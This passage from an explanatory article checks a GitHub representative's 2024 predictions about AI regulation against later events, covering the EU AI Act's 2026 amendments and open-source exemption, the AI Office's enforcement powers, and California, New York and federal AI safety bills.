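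Even so, the amendments affect open-source developers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The open-source exemption has never covered banned systems, so an openly licensed image generator is not exempt from this ban.

The amendments are also relevant to a complaint about enforcement. Three months earlier, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) had argued in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that open-source providers declare their own compliance, that regulators can't verify it, and that developers outside Europe can ignore the rules without meaningful consequences. The AI Office can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines, which answers part of the complaint. But some of the penalties are a percentage of turnover, so they don't threaten a volunteer group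 abroad that has no turnover.

### What McKinley expected in 2024

McKinley's fullest known comments on AI law are in a September 2024 Tech Brew interview, *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source*. Asked whether the AI Act had done enough for open source, she said it "still remains to be seen". She was glad the Act addressed the subject, but much of the practical guidance was still unwritten, and she wanted to know whether developers could follow it.

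McKinley's caution was sensible. Osborne credited open-source advocates with one improvement to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, the removal of a requirement that developers have an acceptable use policy. The 2026 amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and the bodies meant to assess compliance weren't ready. McKinley had expected such standards to be important, according to Sumability's brief news summary, *GitHub Lobbies for Open Source Protections in New EU AI Act*.

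The interview also covered two California bills. SB 1047 would have required safeguards for the largest AI models, and AB 3211 would have made platforms detect and label AI-generated images. GitHub had held a public discussion of SB 1047 in San Francisco, but McKinley didn't support or oppose either bill. She was concerned with whether requirements would be clear and would work in practice, and gave the example of a mandatory consent banner that doesn't suit the system that has to display it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and AB 3211 never became law.

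She still expected "a slew" of similar state bills, and she was right. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also concerns the safety of the largest models. MultiState (2025) reported that the law requires AI developers with revenue of at least $500 million to write safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Nearly all the volunteers and academics GitHub had worried about fall below that threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that one in Illinois is due at the start of the same year.

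McKinley was more hesitant about a federal law, saying she didn't "necessarily expect it in the next year". She compared AI to privacy, where states had passed their own laws while Congress failed to agree on a national one. She was also right about this, though it was a fairly safe prediction. A year later, MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* reported that two senators had only just introduced a bill to require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal risk evaluation programme.

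She also guessed that Europe would remain the leading regulator for the foreseeable future. GitHub's lobbying offers some support for this. In its 2026 dispute with California, the company argued that the EU's code of practice on transparency was the better model because it lets open-source developers comply by telling users about good practice in their documentation.

Her remark about "societal resilience" is the hardest to judge. She thought attention was shifting from regulation alone towards preparing society for AI, for example by training people to use it and building defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. She was talking mainly about investment, but gave no amount or date to check. Laws may therefore be the wrong place to look for the shift, and they show little sign of it. The new state laws mostly regulate developers, and in 2026 the EU relaxed its rule on AI literacy, so that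 companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.
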